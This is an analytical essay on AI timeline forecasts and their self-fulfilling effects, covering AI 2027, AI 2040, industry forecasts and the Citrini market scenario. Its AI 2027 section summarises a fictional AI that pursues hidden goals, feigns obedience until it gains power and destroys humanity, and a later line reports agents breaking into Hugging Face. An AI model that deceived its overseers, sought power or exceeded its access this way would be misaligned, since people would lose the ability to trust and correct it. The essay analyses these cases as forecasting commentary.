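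A hypothetical example shows why a forecast is weaker evidence when the speaker has something to sell. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI is two years away. A well-informed expert with nothing to sell would say so 90% of the time if it was true and 10% of the time if it was false. After hearing the expert, the official should raise the estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Suppose a company head would also say so 90% of the time if it was true, but 60% of the time if it was false. After hearing only the company head, the official should raise the estimate to just 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%.

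If three company heads made the announcement independently, the estimate would reach 46%. If all three made it because investors expect it, the second and third announcements would not raise the estimate further. Von der Leyen's staff cited three company heads and one professor, and in this example the professor's statement alone could be stronger evidence than the other three together.

OpenAI's dated goals are closer to plans than to predictions. In September 2026, the company announced in a post, *Research acceleration*, that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November post shows real progress, since the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was double that of March. But OpenAI chose the goal and its deadline, gave it a name loose enough to fit a system that fails about half the time, and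 decided when it had been met.

OpenAI was carrying out its own plan, so meeting the deadline is evidence of good planning and inside knowledge, but little evidence that the forecast fulfilled itself. Publishing the 2028 target could still have some effect if staff work harder to avoid missing a public date or competitors bring their own projects forward.

### Anthropic's date so far

Anthropic's forecast has not yet failed, but it probably will. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it around a 6% chance of coming true. To make the forecast testable, the piece proposed that powerful AI should at least be able to do virtually all AI research and development without people, so the forecast would be wrong if AI clearly could not do this by the start of July 2027.

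The author also worked out intermediate milestones. By March 2026, AI would have to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take an AI company's employee a day. By June, it would have to do the same with tasks that take two weeks, and by September with tasks that take many months. By December, it would have to do practically all research engineering. METR's trend at the time pointed to much slower progress, with AI reaching 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026 on tests where the answers are easy to check.

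Progress since then has been faster than that trend but slower than Anthropic's schedule required. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. Redwood's analysis halves such figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering work, which gives about 13.5 hours. That is more than the day's work required by March 2026 but far less than the two weeks required by June. Public models were therefore at least five months behind schedule, though companies may have better unreleased ones.

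METR also found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, models will manage tasks of about 126 hours, or three working weeks, by July 2027. A system that could complete well-defined tasks of that length half the time would be extremely useful, but it could not replace a laboratory's entire research staff. For Anthropic to be right, progress would have to speed up a great deal in the next few months.

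### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| What forecasters had to predict | Forecast | Result |
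|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
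| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. The rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts. Anthropic's date for powerful AI, early 2027, was about two years away when the company published it. If leaders' dates are up to 12 months late however far ahead they forecast, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028. If everything takes up to three times as long as they say, it could arrive as late as 2031.

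The scorecard doesn't show why the leaders did best. They may have understood the technology better, carried out their own plans, or attracted the money that made their forecasts come true. Any of these would make the builders' forecasts nearly right and everyone else's too slow. Revenue is an especially poor test of foresight, because a company can raise it by spending more on computers and sales staff.

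Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. His forecast is hard to explain as self-fulfilling because he made it in July 2025, when he no longer ran any of the companies that achieved that progress.

The effect of money also has a rough upper limit. Suppose, generously, that compute would have grown only twofold a year instead of fourfold during those 18 months without the leaders' promises. The industry would then have ended the period with the compute it actually had nine months earlier. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores this high in about 2030, more than three years later than they came. Extra money from the promises could therefore explain only part of the gap, and outsiders could also see the spending and allow for it in their forecasts. But this estimate covers only the promises made in those 18 months. Altman was already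 asking for "a Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of today's industry grew out of ten years of such requests.

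## AI 2027, a scenario its authors hoped would not come true

On April 3, 2025, a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of about 50 pages in which an American company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors hoped it would turn out wrong, whereas company leaders usually want their dates for advanced AI to come true. Its best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter scenario in 2021. By the group's own account, that scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

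Kokotajlo's co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the group's material into a readable story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. They wrote theirs one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

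### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, so each model speeds up work on the next. China brings its AI companies together under state direction in mid-2026 and steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic research |
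|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help engineers write code | 1.5 times normal |
| March 2027 | Any coding task, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 4 times |
| August 2027 | All AI research tasks, at the level of the best researchers | 25 times |
| September 2027 | AI research, better than any person | 50 times |

Superintelligence follows in December. The extract Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the reasoning behind these dates. AI 2027 estimates that people working without AI would need about three and a half years to get from the March system to the August one. But AI would make research five times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast by the end. If the speed-up grows exponentially in between, the 42 months shrink to 42 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or a little over four months.

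To date the March system, which it calls a superhuman coder, AI 2027 extends METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts from 30-minute tasks and a doubling time of four months, and assumes that each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. It estimates that a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks that take a person about a year. If a year has 2,000 working hours, that is 12 doublings away, which would take 4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15, or about 23 months. Counting from April 2025, this gives March 2027. If every doubling took four months, the date would be spring 2029.

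The date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that doublings get quicker. Under that assumption, even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than 27 months, so AI's starting capability hardly matters. Peter Johnson objected that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The AI Futures Project conceded that it had put this part of the model together quickly and should make clearer how much it affects the forecast. The project still considered an accelerating trend a real possibility, and said its views rested more on a second method that this problem affected much less.

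The story splits into two endings when a committee of ten votes on whether to slow down, after researchers find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is pursuing its own goals. In the "race" ending, the company, OpenBrain, carries on, the AI pretends to be obedient until people have given it enough power, and everyone dies. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the "slowdown" ending, in which the US government pools the country's computing power, outside researchers join the safety work, and OpenBrain returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful possibility.

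AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings. A footnote explains that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". The stated goal is accuracy, which is awkward for a warning, because the forecast will look wrong if people act on it.

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain lets its models think in long lists of numbers, called neuralese, instead of in words. This makes the models more capable but leaves people unable to follow their reasoning. Alexander, who also helped the AI Futures Project with its blog, hoped the story would lead real researchers considering neuralese to think, "Hey, isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" If a company rejected neuralese and cited the story as a reason, that would be good evidence that the forecast was self-defeating.

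### The year in the title

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, or mode, for a superhuman coder to arrive. When the scenario came out, their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of having one, ranged from 2028 to 2030. As in Legg's forecast, a long tail of late dates put the median after the mode. The tail partly reflected possible shocks such as a market crash or a war over Taiwan.

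The median forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The milestone also changed from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group considers this slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
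|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo attributed the first change to better models of progress and to slightly slower progress than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the second change. By then, METR's task lengths were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had assumed, and new coding agents had impressed both forecasters.

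In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again, using a simpler method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. But the present speed-up is hard to measure. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

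The group also decided to assume in all later forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Such a forecast cannot defeat itself by prompting governments to step in, because it only covers the case in which they don't. It is useful to officials who need to know what will happen if they do nothing. It is less useful to anyone planning around the actual date, who would also have to estimate how governments will react.

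### What readers remembered

Few readers distinguished the mode from the median. The New York Times published its interview with Kokotajlo on May 15, 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The authors had chosen the year for their title, and they did not explain it in a note at the top of the website until November 22, more than seven months after publication.

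The confusion affected news coverage when their forecasts changed. In January 2026, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that this and several other articles contained substantial errors. Reporters had compared the old mode with the new medians, so Kokotajlo's forecast seemed to have moved by almost three years, from 2027 to late 2029, when his median had moved by one or two. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

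The scenario's effects depend on what people think it forecast. An official who believed that experts expected superintelligence in 2027 had more reason to be alarmed in 2025, and to dismiss the experts in January 2026, than one who knew their median estimates.

### Attention and Vice President Vance

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The authors appeared on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork and on conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme, and members of the group gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox wrote in 2026 that millions had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance.

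Vance mentioned *AI 2027* in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat dated May 21, seven weeks after the scenario was published (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). He said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

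AI 2027 arguably failed as a warning. Its authors wanted to warn people about AI that nobody controls, but much of the plot concerns a contest with China, and a reader could easily take it as a thriller about Chinese spies. A vice president who had read it treated a pause mainly as a way to lose that contest.

Others thought the answer was a remarkable success. American officials had talked about beating China in new technologies for over a decade, so Vance did not need *AI 2027* for that idea. But only three months after his dismissive speech in Paris, he now treated a pause as a possibility and asked a sensible question about it.

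The second reading fits the timing better, but it credits the scenario for Vance's answer to a question from Douthat. Vance did not bring up a pause himself, and "I don't know" was not a commitment to anything. The scenario may have changed how he thought about AI, but it had no visible effect on what he did. In July 2025, the White House published a plan to win the race, and in 2026 Vance was still saying that President Trump "wants us to win the AI race", while also trying to balance safety against innovation (The Dialog's *Magnificent humanity*).

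AI 2027 also contained a partial answer to Vance's question. In August 2027, both governments consider an arms control treaty for AI. China has an interest in one because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. AI 2027 therefore suggested that China might well agree to stop, but only in a few sentences of a long story about a race. The exchange would have been a good opportunity to explain how each country could check that the other had paused, but the scenario's authors had not yet published a proposal for this.

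### Saffron Huang's objection

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, objected to the whole approach soon after publication. Jessica's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* reproduces Huang's post and a long conversation between the two. Huang argued that the authors' emphasis on their research and forecasting records would make people think the events were basically inevitable. She also asked why, if the authors did not want the story to come true, they hid that wish in a footnote instead of pointing out where people could change course.

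Huang objected that companies in the story replace workers as soon as AI is good enough, as if no manager had to decide to do it. She also noted that humanity's survival depends on a committee vote that could go 6–4 or 4–6, so readers who are not on the committee appear to have no part to play. In her reading, the slowdown ending relies on luck, technical work and good people winning power struggles, with little of the international coordination that is central to climate policy. She also thought it was misleading to describe one precise future and then say that the uncertainty was enormous, because readers would remember the precise future.

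A friend who worked in AI safety had told Huang that the scenario was depressing. A warning could fulfil itself this way if the people most likely to prevent a disaster decide that they can't. But one discouraged friend is weak evidence, and other readers may have felt more determined. A survey experiment can measure such reactions by giving randomly chosen groups different dates for advanced AI, then asking everyone the same questions about regulation. If half of people initially support a rule, reliably detecting a five-point change takes nearly 1,600 people per group. Even then, the result would describe ordinary people's opinions just after reading a date, which may be a poor guide to how officials and engineers behave.

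Kokotajlo answered Huang online. By her account, he said the authors did not expect to influence events very much. He said they would publish a positive vision and recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading. He also argued that, since there were "no adults in the room", a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes. Huang found this reasonable, but thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence and could have waited to publish everything together.

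Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would read the scenario, and told Lawfare in August 2026 that it "blew up bigger than expected". He may still have been right about its effect on events. The companies were already trying to build superintelligence, and Altman had said so publicly in January 2025. The largest investment plans of that year also came before the scenario or had other causes.

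The promised recommendations appeared in July 2026, fifteen months after the scenario. Huang's advice to wait looks good in hindsight, at least with Vance, because Vance asked about China while he was paying attention to *AI 2027*. But if the group had held the scenario until the plan was ready, Vance would not have read it in 2025, and the group would have missed more than a year of criticism that helped improve its forecasts.

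Public discussion of *AI 2027* took place mostly among people already interested in AI. One reader wrote an alternative story in which AGI comes later, and another group published a scenario called *Europe 2031*. The authors also took bets, including one for $100 with Diego Basch, who bet that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. They had predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. In August 2026, they called public concern their biggest predictive error because the survey they were using showed no progress, although they thought people were much more aware of AI than a year before.

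The story could also fulfil itself through AI training. AI systems learn from text on the internet, so a model trained on many stories about AI deceiving its makers might learn to do the same. AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self fulfilling* accepts that this can happen under the right conditions, but calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" next to the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI. That is a fair argument about the effect of one more story, but it does not show that all the stories together are harmless.

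### Foresight or influence

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reviewed the scenario in April 2026. It was not a neutral judge, because its staff had contributed to the original timeline forecast, but they had been the most sceptical contributors, with a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. The review found many similarities between the story and real events:

- In the story, OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to write code and browse the web. Anthropic described the hacking skills of Mythos Preview in much the same way. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that was 27 years old.
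- OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself, much as Anthropic limited access to Mythos.
- The Defense Department hires OpenBrain for work on cyber operations and data analysis. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.
- The government removes people sympathetic to AI safety from OpenBrain. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the whole company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the designation.

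FutureSearch moved its median only from 2032 to 2031. Its reviewer admitted that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right or measure how close they came. Readers may also see matches with real events where there are none. For example, the story's officials remove individual employees they suspect of disloyalty, while the real dispute was about what a company would let the military do with its models.

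AI 2027 almost certainly predicted the hacking skill without helping to cause it. Publishing a story cannot teach a model to find flaws in software, and the scenario had explained in advance why the skill would appear. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and it signed the contract only three months after the scenario came out, which left little time for a large organisation to read a story and act on it. The scenario more plausibly influenced the decision to limit access to Mythos, because people at AI companies choose what to release and many of them knew the scenario. But the danger was enough to justify that decision, and OpenBrain had a different motive in the scenario, where it mainly wanted to use its model for its own research.

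The prediction about China is the most revealing because belief could most easily have made it true. Chinese leaders who read that the United States expected a race could have responded by starting one. By August 2026, the authors had concluded that the part of the story titled "China Wakes Up" had not happened. They had been about right that Chinese models would lag by roughly six months, and they estimated that AI overall was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in the story. AI 2027 was thus most accurate about technical progress, which a story can do little to change, and did badly on the political reaction it might have provoked. This pattern suggests that the authors foresaw the technology but that the scenario had little influence on events.

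### AI 2040: Plan A

The group published its recommendations on July 9, 2026, again as a story. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its authors think should happen, and they hope publishing it will make that outcome more likely. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The title could mislead readers, as the previous one did. Someone who sees only the two titles might conclude that the group's forecast had slipped by 13 years, but Larsen's median forecast was 2030, and Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner.

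Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo". The authors wanted the last stage of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This time they pointed out the choices that Huang had missed in *AI 2027*, in a chart of five plans for an American president:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
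| D | Races as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, by means that range from export controls to military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slow, verified approach to superintelligence |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Under Plan A, which the authors recommend, all new AI chips go to two kinds of data centre. The first kind answers customers' questions and stays private, but slow connections between its chips make it very inefficient for training new models. Training and research take place in the second kind, where inspectors from several countries watch and the operators publish everything. Countries could then check each other's compliance with the agreement. Publishing the research would also help more companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or country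 controlled the most advanced AI.

One danger of the plan is that if the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it and could race faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times more would make it ten times as fast. A last stage that would have taken a year would then take about five weeks. The authors therefore want both governments to have switches that destroy the new data centres. A cruder alternative is to build America's data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

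The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the group for reinforcing the idea of a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors had used this framing because Washington already thought that way, and that it might have been better to stress that nobody wins a race to build AI they cannot control. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story until the two countries make a deal. He now thinks strict rules at home would make a deal easier to reach. By then, his group was writing for officials who might do what it described. An official who followed the story literally would wait for China, so a mistake about the order of events could do more harm than it would in a prediction.

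### The employees' petition

After *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition. Kokotajlo said in the Lawfare interview, recorded on August 3, that they wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition, which he found very encouraging because until recently the companies had basically planned to race.

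The petition came less than four weeks after the plan and asked for something close to what the plan recommended. But also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who build such agents could understand why that was alarming without reading a scenario. After the break-in, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments would choose Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his estimate of the chance of an unrestricted race from 30% to 20%.

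Kokotajlo did not claim that *AI 2040* caused the petition. The plan may have given some employees a clearer idea of what to ask for, and *AI 2027* may have prepared them for it a year earlier. But a petition with 1,000 signatures takes time to organise. If the organisers started before July 9, the published plan cannot have been their original reason, although it could still have persuaded some colleagues to sign.

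## The Citrini scenario and the share sell-off of February 2026

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay describing a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis. American shares fell on Monday, so investors may have reacted within a day. Vice President Vance mentioned *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario, seven weeks after it came out. Share prices are easier to measure than a politician's opinions, but other events that weekend could also have contributed to the fall.

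### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. Lichtenberg's *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026) describes Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, as a former Los Angeles paramedic who had been warning about office jobs since at least April 2025. The idea came from the investor Alap Shah, who asked what would happen if AI optimists were right and this turned out to be bad for the economy. Both men invest, so readers had reason to ask which investments the two held.

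In the story, companies begin replacing office workers with AI agents in early 2026. Profits rise, and the S&P 500 share index approaches 8,000 in October. But laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less. Those companies protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, which reduces spending again. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake". In 2027, software companies start to default on their loans because customers can now build their own software, and the losses spread to the life insurers that financed much of the lending. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and investors doubt whether even the safest borrowers can repay their mortgages.

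In Citrini's scenario, the recession doesn't reduce spending on AI, as a recession normally would, because companies replace staff with AI. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending on the two has fallen by $15 million.

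The essay also contains an AI timeline, though only as background to the plot. In it, AI is close to AGI by mid-2028. AI agents write practically all code and complete research tasks that take many weeks, and the best are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things".

The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare readers for unlikely but very bad outcomes. According to Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded it, the essay ends back in February 2026, when there is still time to prepare.

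### Monday's prices

On Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones average fell 821 points, or 1.7%. A fund that tracks software companies lost 4.7%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Payment and delivery companies that Citrini had named also fell, but several other large falls had separate explanations.

| Company | Change on February 23 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
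| American Express | −7.2% | The essay: its well-paid customers lose their jobs, and AI agents avoid card fees |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | The essay: AI agents pick the cheapest delivery app |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | The essay: AI agents avoid card fees |
| KKR | −8.9% | The essay, or a similar firm's limits on withdrawals the week before |
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's announcement that Claude can modernise old IBM software |
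| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws |
| Williams-Sonoma | −6.0% | Higher tariffs on imports |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | A snowstorm |

President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new worldwide tariff would be 15% instead of 10%. The Associated Press's same-day report on the sell-off, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), covered the tariffs, the snow and investors' fear of AI, but did not mention Citrini.

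That fear was also weeks old. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces the series of sell-offs to January 30, when Anthropic released add-ons that adapt Claude to sales, marketing and other office work. Early in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay in which he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans, and told office workers to be afraid. The essay had 85 million views by the end of the month. On February 12, the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it fell after Citrini's essay, and the software company AppLovin lost 19.7% even though it reported better profits than analysts expected (Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026)).

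### Measuring the effect of an essay

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first look at several months before the news to see how the share usually moves with the market. They then subtract the return this pattern predicts from the actual return, and call the difference the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β·Rₘ)

Here R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

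American Express returned −7.20% on Monday and the S&P 500 −1.04%. If α is 0 and β is 1, the abnormal return is −6.16%. If β is 1.5, it is −5.64%, so the exact value of β makes little difference when the market fell so little. The choice of benchmark matters more. At one point during the day, Briefing.com reported the financial sector down 3.4% and American Express down about 7.6%, which leaves only 4.2 points unexplained. But the essay's scenario was also bad for banks and lenders, so subtracting the sector's fall may remove part of the essay's effect.

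An event study can show that a fall was unusual, but not which piece of news caused it. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied the same days and attributed the fall instead to Anthropic's announcement about COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Gong compared 8 technology service companies and 16 financial companies, including American Express, with a benchmark of 7 large software and infrastructure companies. From February 23 to 25, the service companies did 6.4 percentage points worse than the benchmark and the financial companies 2.6 points worse, with nearly all of the difference arising on Monday, February 23.

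Anthropic's announcement explains the service companies' losses well, because many of them are paid to maintain or replace old software. It explains the financial companies' losses poorly because, as Gong points out, cheaper modernisation could save them money. Citrini's essay did give investors a reason to sell financial shares. But 16 financial companies falling on the same day are not 16 independent pieces of evidence, because whatever lowered one share price probably lowered the others.

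The timing also points to the essay. *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* (Kawa) described heavy selling of Mastercard, Visa and American Express at around 11 a.m., while Anthropic's announcement came at midday, according to *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street*. However, the essay had been online since Sunday, and the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*). If investors had already read and believed the essay, prices should have opened lower. Many of them probably discovered it during the morning. By 11 a.m., the post linking to it had 4.5 million views, and van Geelen's profile was one of the two most viewed on the Bloomberg terminals that professional traders use.

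The essay therefore probably caused much of the unusual fall in payment and delivery shares, some of the fall in software shares, and a smaller part of the fall in the whole market.

### Why fiction could move prices

Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. But a scenario can give investors a reason to sell even if they neither mistake it for a prediction nor consider it likely. The S&P 500 had closed at about 6,910 on Friday. In the story, it ends 38% below 8,000, at about 4,960, which is 28% below Friday's close. If investors decided this outcome was 3.7 percentage points more likely than they had thought, and changed no other opinion, the index should have fallen by 1%.

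Investors may also have sold because they expected others to. Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America compared the episode to "a bank run triggered by unfounded rumors of insolvency", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The week the AI scare turned real*. But American Express can keep serving its customers when its shares fall by 7%, unlike Merton's bank, which was ruined by the run.

The market rebounded on Tuesday, according to The Spokesman-Review. Gong's figures suggest that by the end of Wednesday the financial companies had regained only about 0.3 of the 2.9 points they had lost relative to the benchmark on Monday. After that, other events make the essay's effect impossible to isolate. Long Angle's *Software vs. AI Q1 2026* (2026) reports that an index of software shares had fallen 25.7% for the year by the end of March, but part of that fall came from the war between the United States, Israel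 and Iran. In the July rout, by contrast, the companies building AI infrastructure fell, while many software shares rose.

### Citadel Securities' reply

On February 24, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. It expected companies to adopt AI slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as they had adopted earlier technologies. It also argued that Citrini had left out the effect of AI adoption on the price of computing power. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, companies would stop replacing people.

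The data on jobs and AI use are a weak test of Citrini's scenario, because its recession does not begin until 2027. In the scenario, unemployment has not risen dramatically by the end of 2026, so Benjamin Todd's finding in October that AI had not yet had a large effect on employment does not contradict it.

Citadel Securities' main objection was that, as a matter of accounting, output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because somebody must be buying the extra output. This is correct, but Citrini's scenario mostly avoids the contradiction, because spending on AI supports the economy in 2026 and output shrinks in 2027. The two disagree mainly about what replaces the spending that the lost wages funded. Suppose companies cut $30 million of wages, of which workers had spent $27 million. If the money goes instead to shareholders and AI companies, who spend 40% of it ($12 million) on consumption,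 consumer spending falls by $15 million. Investment or government spending then has to fill the gap. Citadel Securities expected that it would, partly because democratic governments would step in.

Citrini's scenario has some historical support. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The pause shows that workers can wait a long time to benefit from a new technology, but it doesn't support the predicted crash, because the British economy kept growing.

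Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting slump would need rapid adoption, almost total replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Even that would nearly justify Monday's fall if investors had previously ignored the possibility. One participant in LessWrong's discussion of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* defended the essay with a similar argument, that the Federal Reserve could probably prevent the crisis by creating money, but even a 95% chance of its doing so leaves a 5% risk.

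### Job cuts before AI can do the work

The scenario could be partly self-fulfilling if employers believed it. A company that expects AI to take over a job next year may stop hiring for it now. If enough companies do this, unemployment rises, even if AI turns out to be unable to do the work and they eventually have to hire again.

Entry-level jobs are especially exposed because a company can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In February 2026, ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) broadened this forecast to half of all white-collar jobs in five years. It also reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, expected AI to be able to replace most office work within 12 to 18 months.

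Some employers seem to act on such expectations. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 that, of about 1,000 executives surveyed in December 2025, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. These are shares of executives, not of jobs, and a company that hired too many people in the pandemic may prefer to blame AI. The survey also came before both viral essays, so neither can have caused those cuts.

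On the Thursday after Citrini's essay, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut about 40% of its staff, saying AI tools had changed how to run a company. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. A company is unlikely to plan a cut of that size in four days, so the essay was probably not the reason. The rise in Block's share price may have influenced other companies more than the essay did, because their directors saw that investors would reward such cuts.

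Each company also has little reason to worry about the effect on the economy. If it cuts $30 million in wages and its former employees spend $27 million less, it loses only $270,000 in sales, assuming 1% of that spending used to go to the company. It would therefore make the cut even if it fully believed Citrini's essay.

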